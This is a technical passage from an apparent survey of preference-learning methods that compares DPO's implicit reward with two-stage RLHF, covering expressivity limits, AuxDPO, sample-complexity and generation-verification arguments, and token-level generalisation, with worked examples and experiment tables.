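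Equal counts are not always right, however. Suppose the base model starts at $t=2$, where it gives A 87%, B 2% and C 12%, for an average reward of 0.90. With all pairs compared equally often and $\beta$ still at 1, DPO again lowers $t$ by 0.43. This change helped the uniform model, but here it reduces the average reward to 0.87, because most of the probability that A loses goes to C, the worst response. The two-stage solution instead raises $t$ to about 2.7. With the ten-to-one data that harmed the uniform model, DPO would raise $t$ to 2.40 and the average reward to 0.92. The safe proportions therefore depend on the base model, and a developer would have to know the true rewards to work them out.

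### Which method wins when one of the models is too weak

The example is somewhat unfair to DPO because it restricts the policy to a line but lets the explicit reward model express any reward. Shi and colleagues consider restrictions on the policy and on the reward model separately, again assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They judge a policy by RLHF's KL-penalised objective, computed with the true reward.

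| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy class contains the optimal policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimal policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, and DPO may do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the optimal policy, and RLHF may do worse |
| No | No | Either can win |

To show that a weak policy can harm DPO, Shi and colleagues use what amounts to the same one-parameter family of policies, but with true rewards of 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. All pairs are equally common. Comparisons of A with C push $t$ up and comparisons of B with C push it down by the same amount, so DPO stays at the uniform distribution, which produces C a third of the time. The two-stage solution does better when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=0.1$ it puts nearly all the probability on A or, equally well, nearly all on B, so it almost never produces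 C.

Gopalan and colleagues call this reward degenerate and symmetric, and DPO staying exactly at the uniform distribution does depend on the tie between A and B. But the example fills a gap in theirs by showing that DPO can fail even with perfectly balanced data. It only works for small $\beta$, because when $\beta$ is above one third, the two-stage solution also stays at the uniform distribution and the two methods do equally well.

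Collecting new comparisons during training does not always help. In another version of the example, Shi and colleagues had DPO collect preferences on responses sampled from the current policy, using a sampling scheme designed to imitate the RLHF objective. In their numerical calculation, this version reached the same inferior policy as ordinary DPO.

DPO has the advantage when the explicit reward model is less expressive than the policy. Suppose the reward model must score C exactly halfway between A and B, while the policy can be any distribution. DPO fits the preferences exactly and reaches the optimal policy. The reward model fits them best by scoring all three responses the same, so reinforcement learning leaves the policy uniform. A developer who pairs a small reward model with a much larger policy risks this outcome, and choosing a larger base model for the policy alone increases the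 mismatch.

If both models are too weak but can express exactly the same rewards, the methods tie, in keeping with Swamy and colleagues' equivalence result. Otherwise the method with the more expressive model class usually has the better chance, but Shi and colleagues construct exceptions in both directions. In one, the reward model can express only a single reward, which wrongly places A well above B. RLHF still beats DPO, 0.73 to 0.67, because optimising this reward happens to cut C's share from 33% to 24%. In another, the reward model gives twice the true gap between the good responses and C. The RLHF policy then moves twice as far as DPO's and loses more through the KL penalty than it gains. Both cases are contrived, but they show that the method with the more expressive class does not always win.

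Shi and colleagues also tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using prompts from a safety dataset. An existing harmlessness classifier served as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layer block and its linear output. For DPO, they used the online version, which trains on newly generated responses.

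RLHF performed better than DPO when the reward was good and the policy was half-frozen, while DPO performed better when the reward model was weak and the policy was fully trainable. When the researchers weakened both, DPO again performed better, which they attributed to the reward model being the weaker of the two. These results support the theory but are not conclusive, because RLHF used the classifier itself in the good-reward condition and so had no reward to learn, and because freezing layers can slow optimisation as well as shrink the policy class.

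Their reading of older results is also open to question. They attribute DPO's win over PPO in the DPO paper's film-review test to a weak reward model, but PPO lost that test even when it used the true reward.

Shi and colleagues expect a policy to fall short more often than a reward model of the same size, because the policy has to spread the reward for a whole response over its individual tokens. If they are right, the most important case in practice is an adequate reward model with an inadequate policy, which is the case Gopalan and colleagues set out to fix.

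### AuxDPO: extra variables for the part of the reward that does not fit

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified method, AuxDPO, which keeps DPO's single training stage but gives every response in the training data an extra adjustable number $\delta$. The margin on a pair becomes

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \delta(x,y_w) - \delta(x,y_l)$$

Without a constraint, the extra numbers could account for all the preferences and the policy would learn nothing. The constraint comes from a study of what two-stage RLHF does near the base model. To a good approximation for large $\beta$, its solution depends on the true reward only through one average over the base model's own responses:

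$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}}\big[r^*(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\big]$$

If we add to the reward any $\delta$ for which the same average is zero, the two-stage policy doesn't change. These $\delta$ form a null space. AuxDPO uses $\delta$ to fit the part of the true reward that lies in this null space, so the policy's parameters have to fit only the rest.

In the three-response example with the uniform base model, the average is zero whenever $\delta$ is the same for A and B, and its value for C is free. The true reward then splits into an expressible part and a null-space part:

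$$(1,\,2,\,0) = (-0.5,\;0.5,\;0) + (1.5,\;1.5,\;0)$$

The policy has to fit only the first part, so $a$ is −0.5 regardless of the proportions of the pairs. Gopalan and colleagues obtained $t=-0.50$ with both the balanced and the lopsided data, for an average reward of 1.20, which is higher than DPO's in both cases. But $t=-0.50$ is the solution of the linear approximation, and it is only half as far from the base model as the exact two-stage solution at $\beta=1$.

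AuxDPO also leaves the set of expressible rewards unchanged. Its extra numbers exist only for training responses, so the reward of any new response is still the log ratio. Gopalan and colleagues write that AuxDPO maintains the correct ordering in this example, but its final policy gives C a probability of 0.30 and the better response, A, only 0.19. The policy ranks the best response first, which matters most for the policy, but the implicit reward still misranks A and C, one of the three pairs.

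On real data, AuxDPO replaces the exact constraint with a penalty. For $n$ pairs, the loss gains the term

$$\lambda\,\left\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\delta(x_i,y_{w,i})\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)+\delta(x_i,y_{l,i})\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)\Big)\right\|^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For large models the method computes it separately for each small batch of pairs, because storing the gradients for the whole dataset is infeasible.

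### What the experiments measured

Gopalan and colleagues compared the methods on three base models, training all of their parameters. The benchmarks were RewardBench 2, a collection of chosen and rejected responses, and MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions that they turned into preference pairs by matching the correct answer with a wrong one. For the in-domain tests, they trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest. For the cross-domain tests, they trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the base model.

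| Base model and benchmark | In-domain: DPO | In-domain: AuxDPO | Cross-domain: DPO | Cross-domain: AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B, RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama3.2-1B, MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama3.2-1B, RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
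| Qwen3-0.6B, RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in every setting, and its lead was generally larger when the training data came from outside the test domain. It did not beat IPO in the cross-domain test on MMLU-Pro with Llama3.2-1B, where IPO reached 14.6%.

Accuracy here means how often the chosen response had higher logits (the model's raw output scores) than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues call this ranking accuracy, and it is not a direct measure of the implicit reward's quality. The percentages also make the gains look larger than they are. An increase of 86.4% is possible only if the base model ranked at most about 54% of the pairs correctly, which is hardly better than guessing.

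A second test used the answers that Llama3.1-8B itself generated to MMLU-Pro questions. The base model answered 25.4% correctly. After cross-domain training on UltraFeedback, DPO reached 27.1% and AuxDPO 39.3%. After in-domain training, they reached 46.6% and 52.0%. In some subjects, cross-domain DPO did worse than the base model. In history, accuracy fell from 38.1% to 32.6% with DPO but rose to 47.4% with AuxDPO.

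These are sizeable gains on a measure that matters to users, but they don't establish why AuxDPO works. Gopalan and colleagues ran no two-stage RLHF on these language models, so the results can't show whether AuxDPO brought the policy closer to the RLHF solution, as the theory predicts. Their experiment on the two smaller models, in which they varied how much of the network they trained, is better evidence. AuxDPO had a marked advantage when they trained only the last layer block, or a small adapter inserted into it. We would expect this if a model with fewer trainable parameters can express less of the true reward.

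### Does the limit bind in large models?

The claim that the base model's gradients determine the available rewards relies on a large $\beta$, and it may fail at a common setting such as $\beta=0.1$. At that setting the policy may have to move far to express a reward, and a neural network's gradients change as its parameters do. The patterns of scores available at the end of training then differ from the base model's. AuxDPO's guarantee has the same weakness, because it uses the gradients at the starting point throughout. The projection result holds for any $\beta$, and so does the ratio of 3.65 in the three-response example, where the surface is a straight line.

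In the example, the approximation error has little effect on the policy even at $\beta=0.1$. The linear formula puts the two-stage solution at $t=-5$ and the exact solution is about $t=-20$, but both policies choose B more than 99% of the time. However, a policy with one parameter and three responses is a poor guide to how a transformer behaves so far from its starting point.

A more serious objection is that large models have far more parameters than training pairs. The version of UltraFeedback that Gopalan and colleagues describe has about 340,000 pairs, so training all the parameters of Llama3.1-8B means adjusting more than 23,000 parameters per pair. If the base model's gradients for all the training responses are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then changing the parameters can produce any list of rewards for these responses, at least in the linear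 approximation. The model can then express the true reward exactly on the training data, and DPO does not have to fit one pair worse to fit another better.

This creates a difficulty for AuxDPO too. When the gradients are linearly independent, only $\delta = 0$ satisfies the null-space constraint exactly, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. The gradients for a batch of a few pairs in a space of 8 billion dimensions will almost certainly be linearly independent. The implementation keeps $\delta$ nonzero, in the paper's words "to avoid the trivial solution", so it must violate the constraint to some degree. The gains with full training may therefore have another cause. For example, the extra numbers may absorb part of the margin on each pair, which would keep the policy from fitting individual labels too closely. A control run with the extra numbers but no null-space penalty would help separate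 the two explanations.

Gopalan and colleagues can reply that a reward has to be right for all responses, including the vast majority that no dataset contains, and that 8 billion parameters are still very few by that standard. This is true, but their theorem is then much less informative, because it identifies the reward that DPO reaches when the data cover enough pairs to determine a single point on the surface. With fewer pairs than parameters, many points on the surface fit the data equally well and give different rewards to unseen responses. Which of them DPO reaches depends on the base model's gradients and on the optimiser.

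The limit on expressible rewards is most plausible as an explanation for errors on new responses when a developer trains only a small adapter or a few layers on a large dataset. When a developer trains all of a model's billions of parameters, these errors more probably come from how the network generalises the reward beyond its training pairs.

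## The view that a reward carried by next-token probabilities is harder to learn

Even if some setting of a network's parameters expresses the true reward, training has to find that setting from a limited number of comparisons. An explicit reward model scores a response after reading all of it. The implicit reward adds up one term per token, and each term depends on a probability the model assigns before reading the rest of the response. Shi and colleagues argue that DPO therefore has to learn something more complicated than the reward itself, which takes more data.

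### What each token has to encode

Suppose the reward is 1 for a couplet that rhymes and 0 for one that doesn't. A judge only has to compare the ends of the two lines. A policy generates text from left to right, so it has to produce the last word of the first line before the second line exists, and some words are much easier to rhyme than others.

The closed-form solution determines how strongly the best policy favours the easy words. For an unfinished response $p$, called a prefix, define the value

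$$V(x,p) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,p)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

The average runs over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the response. Once the response is complete there is nothing left to average, and the value is simply the reward. Before the first token, the value is $\beta\log Z(x)$. In between, each value follows from those one token further on:

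$$V(x,p) = \beta\log\sum_{v}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,p)\,e^{V(x,pv)/\beta}$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $pv$ is the prefix with $v$ added to it.

To find the best policy's probability for the next token, add up the closed-form probabilities of all responses that begin with $pv$ and divide by the same sum for $p$. The factor $Z(x)$ cancels, which leaves

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(v\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,p)} = V(x,pv) - V(x,p)$$

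A token's share of the implicit reward is therefore the amount by which it changes the value of the text so far. Over a whole response the intermediate values cancel, and the shares sum to $r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$, as in the original derivation. Shi and colleagues take this token-level form of the solution from Rafailov and colleagues' follow-up to the DPO paper, *From r to Q\** (2024).

The value is a soft average of the future reward. It lies between the ordinary average and the maximum, and it moves towards the maximum as $\beta$ gets smaller. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the reference model succeeds from a given prefix with probability $q$, the formula becomes

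$$V = \beta\log\big(1-q+q\,e^{1/\beta}\big)$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponential is about 22,000. The table gives values for three line endings, with invented chances of finding a rhyme.

| Last word of the first line | Chance that the reference model finds a rhyme | Value at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| day | 1 in 2 | 0.93 |
| film | 1 in 100 | 0.54 |
| month | 1 in a million | 0.002 |

The best policy multiplies the odds of "day" over "film" by about 50, and the odds of "day" over "month" by nearly 11,000. To get these factors right, the network has to estimate how often the reference model would go on to rhyme with each possible line ending, which the judge does not have to do.

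Probabilities can't exceed 1, which limits how much reward a single token can add. The policy therefore can't always leave the first line unchanged and express the whole reward at the final word. After "day", the reference model produces a rhyme half the time. The policy can at most double that probability, so a rhyme can add no more than $0.1\times\log 2$, or 0.07. After "month", a rhyme can add the full reward of 1, because the reference model almost never produces one. The two couplets should have the same reward, and only the different contributions of their first lines can make their totals equal. By the representation theorem, there is no other way to divide the reward among the tokens, since only one distribution has a log ratio equivalent to a given reward. An explicit reward model that added up an unconstrained score for every token could put the whole reward on the last one.

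### The same reward on two base models

The values depend on how the reference model would continue, so the same reward requires different changes in different base models. In the following example, a correct solution to a maths problem earns a reward of 1, $\beta$ is again 0.1, and the chances of success are made up. The example follows one correct solution through three stages.

| Point in the solution | Stronger base model: chance of success | Value | Weaker base model: chance of success | Value |
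|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first token | 50% | 0.93 | 0.01% | 0.12 |
| After choosing the right method | 60% | 0.95 | 1% | 0.54 |
| After the main calculation | 90% | 0.99 | 50% | 0.93 |
| Complete | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |

With the stronger base model, the implicit reward is 0.07 for the correct solution and −0.93 for an incorrect one, so training has to make the correct solution twice as likely and the incorrect ones less likely. With the weaker base model, the rewards are 0.88 and −0.12, and the correct solution has to become about 6,900 times as likely. Most of that increase falls on two steps, choosing the method and doing the main calculation. In both cases the correct solution's reward is exactly 1 higher than an incorrect one's, so an explicit reward model would have the same target whichever network it started from.

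We cannot tell from the formula which of the two base models would learn its adjustments from fewer comparisons. A stronger model probably represents more accurately which steps lead to a correct answer, but it also has to detect the errors in wrong solutions to which it assigns relatively high probability.

### Simple rewards that need complicated policies

Shi and colleagues cite Nika and colleagues (2024) for the general point that an optimal policy can be more complex than the reward it optimises. If the policy takes more numbers to describe than the reward, a method that estimates the policy directly has to learn more from the same preference pairs.

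Shi and colleagues try to make this precise with a constructed task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of the $d$ features of a response. The value of a prefix is a soft average of the reward over the reference model's continuations, and this averaging can destroy the sparsity. For example, the reward might depend on ten features of the finished text while the way the reference model continues from a prefix depends on thousands, in which case the value of the prefix also depends on thousands.

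Their error bounds favour two-stage learning only for a limited range of sample sizes. The result requires the number of comparisons, $n$, to be at least of order $d$. At the other end, DPO's lower bound, $d/n$, exceeds the upper bound for two-stage learning, $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, only while

$$n < \frac{d^2}{k\log d}$$

With 10,000 features, and ignoring constants, the range ends at about 1.1 million comparisons if 10 features matter and at about 109,000 if 100 do. It disappears once roughly 1,100 matter. Many preference datasets have sizes within the range for 10 features, but nobody knows what $d$ and $k$ would be for a real language model and real human preferences.

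Razin and colleagues object that the result needs nonstandard reward models and an estimation method tailored to one particular true reward. This is a serious limitation because ordinary training of an explicit reward model minimises the logistic loss over all the weights, without seeking a solution in which only a few are nonzero. The guarantee for two-stage learning doesn't hold without a method that exploits this sparsity. The bounds prove that a separate reward model can greatly reduce the data needed, but not that the reward models people train in practice do so.

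There is some more direct evidence on what DPO demands of a network. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper from a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, reports that the DPO objective takes a larger model to fit well than the training of an explicit reward model does. It attributes the difficulty to the softmax over a large vocabulary in which most tokens are rare. A token's log-probability is its raw score, or logit, minus a term that depends on the scores of every other token in the vocabulary:

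$$\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,p) = z_v - \log\sum_{v'}e^{z_{v'}}$$

The paper proposes dropping the second term and building the reward from the logits alone. That removes the constraint that kept the final word of the couplet from carrying the whole reward, so an improvement would be consistent with the token-level account. But the modified reward no longer comes from a probability distribution, so DPO no longer guarantees that the policy is the best one for its own reward. The change makes most sense for a model that will only score responses, and the paper suggests using it in PRIME, a training method that relies on implicit rewards.

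This work looks preliminary, because the published abstract still contains a "citation needed" placeholder. Needing more capacity is also different from generalising poorly, because a network large enough to fit its training pairs under both objectives may still rank new responses better under one of them.

### The generation-verification hypothesis

A broader version of the argument, which doesn't depend on tokens, starts from the observation that for many problems checking an answer is easier than finding one. An explicit reward model only has to check answers, whereas DPO trains a model that also writes them. On this hypothesis, the implicit reward is less accurate because the network has to learn the harder task. Razin and colleagues note that earlier work alludes to the idea, including a 2024 paper on RLHF by Dong and colleagues, and Swamy and colleagues develop it into an explanation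 of why two-stage training beats DPO.

If the explicit and implicit rewards can express exactly the same functions, both methods choose from the same set of candidates, and standard learning theory gives no reason why one should need more data. Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that large neural networks usually learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they could express either. On this account, an explicit reward model quickly learns a rule that is simple when applied to a finished summary. The equivalent policy is a more complicated function, so DPO needs more comparisons to find it.

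The second stage of RLHF keeps this advantage, because it only computes the best policy for the simple reward found in the first stage. Swamy and colleagues prove that two-stage training gives the same result as fitting a policy directly to the preferences, provided that the direct fit considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. The proof assumes exact optimisation and a policy class that contains all of those policies. DPO could in principle match RLHF by searching only those policies, but Swamy and colleagues see no clear way to do this without first training a simple reward model.

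They looked for evidence on the Reddit summarisation task, where an explicit reward model had improved a policy already trained with DPO. In one test of the effect of model size, they had Pythia models write up to 25 summaries of each post, kept the one that an explicit reward model scored highest, and compared it with a human summary. For a policy with 6.9 billion parameters, a much smaller reward model worked almost as well as one of the same size. For a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a much larger reward model brought no discernible improvement, but using a larger policy did.

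This supports the claim that a small network is enough to evaluate summaries. It is weaker evidence that the policy needs a large one, because a larger pretrained model writes better summaries even before preference training. The test doesn't show whether a larger policy does better because of its general writing ability or because a policy that encodes the reward is more complex and needs a larger network.

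Two further experiments were designed to remove the gap between generation and verification. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, so that writing a good summary was hardly more complicated than judging one. GPT-4o supplied the preferences because no human judgements existed. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference that the model cannot see. Judging a summary by this measure requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knew the reference could copy it out. The table compares both results with those for ordinary summaries. All results are for Pythia-1.4B, and the online training starts from the DPO policy and uses an explicit reward model.

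| Task and measure | Offline DPO | After online training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries, win rate | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Two-word summaries, win rate | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| Summaries judged by ROUGE-L | 0.354 | 0.352 |

The benefit of online training nearly disappeared in the first experiment and disappeared in the second, as the hypothesis predicts. A second pass of offline DPO did slightly better on ROUGE-L, at 0.358.

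Other explanations predict the same pattern. Two-word summaries leave only a few tokens over which to spread the reward, so Shi and colleagues' account would also predict a smaller gap. Such short summaries also allow far fewer possible responses, so the preference data cover them better. The ROUGE-L result is even harder to interpret, because a reward model can't learn the hidden references for new posts. Its labels were therefore probably poor, and online training on poor labels wouldn't help, whatever the relation between generation and verification. Swamy and colleagues modestly describe the hypothesis as the one among six that they failed to falsify.

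### Recognising a correct answer without being able to write it

Razin and colleagues can test by proof one version of the hypothesis, that an implicit reward cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones unless the policy learns to produce the correct ones. They call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect response to the same prompt, and ask what such a verifier implies about the policy.

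Take the reference model, multiply the probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The implicit reward of the resulting distribution is exactly $\delta$ higher for correct responses than for incorrect ones. If the reference model answers correctly with probability $q$, the new distribution does so with probability

$$\frac{q\,e^{\delta/\beta}}{1-q+q\,e^{\delta/\beta}} \;\le\; q\,e^{\delta/\beta}$$

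Correct answers therefore never need to become more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely, however hard the problem is. If the base model's chance of success approaches zero as the problems get longer, a perfect verifier's chance of success can approach zero too.

How much this concedes to the other side depends on the numbers. The table applies the formula with $\beta$ at 0.1.

| Reference model's chance of a correct answer | Policy's chance with a margin of 0.1 | Policy's chance with a margin of 1 |
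|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 37 | 99.6% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 368,000 | 1 in 46 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 368 billion | 1 in 45 million |

In the bottom row, the model can verify perfectly and is still useless as a generator. In the top row, a margin of 1 turns a base model that is almost always wrong into a policy that is almost always right. No other policy could achieve this margin with a smaller change in the odds of a correct answer, because a verifier has to multiply those odds by at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For problems that the base model sometimes solves, verifying with a large margin implies generating well. But ranking accuracy doesn't measure the size of the margin, and with a small enough margin a perfect ranking requires hardly any change in what the policy writes.

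The couplets show how a policy can rank correctly while skipping the hard part of the recursion. Suppose training leaves the first line as the base model would write it and only makes the best adjustment to the final word for each first line.

| First line ends in | Implicit reward with a rhyme | Implicit reward without a rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| day | 0.07 | −0.93 |
| month | 1.00 | −0.002 |

Every rhyming couplet has a positive reward and every other couplet a negative one, so the ranking accuracy is 100%, even though the network never had to estimate which first lines are easy to rhyme. The margins are less accurate. A rhyme on "day" has a reward only 0.07 higher than a failed rhyme on "month", which predicts that 52% of judges would prefer it, compared with 73% under the true reward. This error would show up in the likelihood of held-out preferences but not in ranking accuracy. The policy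 would also still end first lines in "month" as often as the base model does, and would then usually fail to find a rhyme.

### The Hamiltonian-cycle test

Razin and colleagues tested their theorem by training an explicit and an implicit reward model from Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles. Every response listed the points of a network in some order, and only the chosen responses formed a valid round trip. The figures are averages over three training runs.

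| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Ranking accuracy on test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

The implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit one, even though its policy could not produce a single cycle for the networks it had trained on. A policy can therefore learn to verify without learning to generate. Both rewards also fit the training pairs perfectly, so a model with a billion parameters had enough capacity for either objective here.

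The result contradicts part of Swamy and colleagues' explanation for why implicit rewards have lower held-out likelihood. They say that an implicit reward must learn something equivalent to a generator to fit the training data, but on this task the implicit reward fitted the data without doing so.

The task may be unusually well suited to a reward that works token by token, though. A list of all the points is a valid round trip exactly when the network connects each point to the next and the last to the first. A mistake therefore appears at an identifiable step, and the policy can learn to lower the probability of moving to an unconnected point. In a misleading summary, by contrast, there may be no single word at fault. The problem is also far beyond the model's ability. When the reference model almost never succeeds, the value of most prefixes is close to zero and the best policy barely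 changes the early tokens. In summarisation and chat, the base model often writes a good response, and small early choices can considerably change the probability that it does.

Razin and colleagues' theorem is also narrower than the claim that implicit rewards are as easy to learn as explicit ones. It proves only that a suitable distribution exists, as the representation theorem did for rewards in general. It doesn't show that a transformer can produce this distribution, that gradient descent will find it, or that finding it takes no more data than training an explicit reward model. The theorem is therefore compatible with Shi and colleagues' argument about sample size.

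Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit rewards are less accurate because they score unfinished text. They trained explicit reward models on the hidden representations at every position of the response, instead of only the last, so that these models also had to use incomplete sentences. This did not account for the difference in accuracy between explicit and implicit rewards. The modified models still had a free linear layer in place of next-token probabilities, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of requiring probabilities to sum to 1.

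Razin and colleagues accept that generation-verification gaps may help to explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO. They dispute only that these gaps explain the lower ranking accuracy of implicit rewards. They propose instead that the lower accuracy comes from how a training step on one response changes the rewards of others that have a similar meaning but different words.

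## The view that the reward follows tokens more than meaning

Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of a response outside the preference data. An explicit reward rises for responses whose hidden representations resemble that of the chosen response. An implicit reward also depends on whether the new response contains the same tokens. If a preferred answer and its paraphrase share few tokens, training on the answer can leave the paraphrase's implicit reward unchanged or even lower it.

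### How one training step spreads to other responses

The analysis assumes that the network's hidden representations stay fixed. Training then changes only the weight vector $u$ of the explicit reward model, or only the unembedding matrix $U$ of the policy. Suppose one step uses the prompt $x$ with its chosen response $y_w$ and its rejected response $y_l$. For another prompt $\bar x$ and response $\bar y$, the explicit reward changes by

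$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g = \sigma\big(r(x,y_l)-r(x,y_w)\big)$ is a weight that makes the step larger when the reward model ranks the pair wrongly. Each vector $h$ represents a prompt together with its whole response. The new response gains reward if its representation has a larger inner product with the chosen response's representation than with the rejected one's. Its wording affects this change only through its representation, which in a language model usually reflects the meaning of the text.

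For a small learning rate, the implicit reward changes by approximately

$$\Delta\hat r(\bar x,\bar y) \approx \eta\,g\,\beta^2\,\big[S(y_w) - S(y_l)\big], \qquad S(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{|\bar y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|y|}\rho_{k,j}(y)\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\; h_{x,y_{<j}}\big\rangle$$

where $g$ now uses the implicit rewards. The double sum pairs every token of the new response with every token of the training response. Each pair contributes the inner product of the hidden representations just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

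$$\rho_{k,j}(y) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = y_j] - \pi_\theta(\bar y_k\mid x,y_{<j}) - \pi_\theta(y_j\mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k}) + \sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<j})$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The next two terms subtract each token's probability at the other token's position. The last term sums over the vocabulary and measures how much the two next-token distributions overlap. The coefficient lies between −2 and 2.

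When the tokens match, the coefficient is positive, and similar contexts have the same effect as in the explicit reward model. When the tokens differ, the coefficient can be negative, especially if each token would be likely in the other's place, as with synonyms in similar sentences. Even trivial differences count, because a vocabulary typically has separate entries for "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front.

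### A one-token example

Suppose the policy answers a question with "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Nope", each a single token, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". All four answers follow the same prompt, so the hidden representation before the answer is the same for all of them, and its squared length joins the common factor. The probability of the new answer and the overlap term appear in both $S(y_w)$ and $S(y_l)$ and cancel. What remains is

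$$\mathbb{1}[\bar y = \text{Yes}] - \mathbb{1}[\bar y = \text{No}] - 0.4 + 0.2$$

For comparison, suppose an explicit reward model represents each answer by two numbers. The first is 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, and the second is 1 for a formal word and 0 for an informal one. The difference between "Yes" and "No" is then (2, 0).

| Answer | Probability | Change in implicit reward | Invented representation | Change in explicit reward |
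|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | +0.8 | (1, 1) | +2 |
| Sure | 0.3 | −0.2 | (1, 0) | +2 |
| No | 0.2 | −1.2 | (−1, 1) | −2 |
| Nope | 0.1 | −0.2 | (−1, 0) | −2 |

Each column of changes omits its own common factor, so the changes can be compared only within a column. The explicit reward changes for "Sure" as it does for "Yes", and for "Nope" as it does for "No". The implicit reward for "Sure" doesn't rise relative to that for "Nope". The step raises the score of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", but it leaves the rows of $U$ for the other two words unchanged. Their probabilities fall only because the softmax total has grown, so they fall in the same proportion.

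The implicit reward orders some new pairs correctly. The reward for "Sure" rises relative to "No", and the reward for "Yes" rises relative to "Nope", because one word in each pair appeared in training. The errors are confined to pairs in which neither word appeared in training.

### Theorem 2: unseen words stay tied

Razin and colleagues turn this example into a theorem. The theorem assumes that hidden representations are fixed, that every training response is a single token, and that both kinds of reward can rank all the training pairs correctly. It also assumes that the policy starts from the reference model and that the learning rate is below a stated limit. The test pairs may use any prompts, but their responses must be single tokens that never occur as responses in the training data.

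Under these conditions, gradient descent brings both rewards to perfect accuracy on the training pairs. But the implicit reward ties on every test pair, as in the tabular case, so its test accuracy is exactly 0.5 at every step. This holds for any hidden representations and any initial unembedding matrix.

The guarantee for the explicit reward model depends on the base model. Let $u^*$ be the shortest weight vector that separates the two responses in every training pair by at least 1:

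$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle u,\; h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\rangle \ge 1 \text{ for every training pair}$$

After enough training, the explicit reward model correctly ranks at least the test pairs that $u^*$ ranks correctly. These can be all the test pairs if the base model represents agreement in much the same way whatever word expresses it. The theorem guarantees little or nothing when the base model's representations are badly organised.

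Real responses have many tokens, and most of them occur somewhere in the training data, so exact ties are rare. The theorem also assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed. When they change, the update contains further terms, which depend on the architecture and are harder to interpret. Razin and colleagues therefore rely on experiments in which they trained all the parameters.

### The Persona experiment

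The Persona dataset contains statements that a model has to agree or disagree with. Razin and colleagues took statements about agreeableness, 80 for training and 40 for testing, and wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree. The chosen response was always one that agreed. They trained both kinds of reward on four base models: Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, which were only pretrained, and the instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Then they measured ranking accuracy on the original responses and on paraphrases.

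| Responses | Prompts | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Original | Test | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1.00 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | Test | 1.00 | 0.019 |

These figures are averages over three training runs for each of the four models. Other learning rates and values of $\beta$ gave similar results. New wording reversed almost every ranking, although new prompts caused no difficulty.

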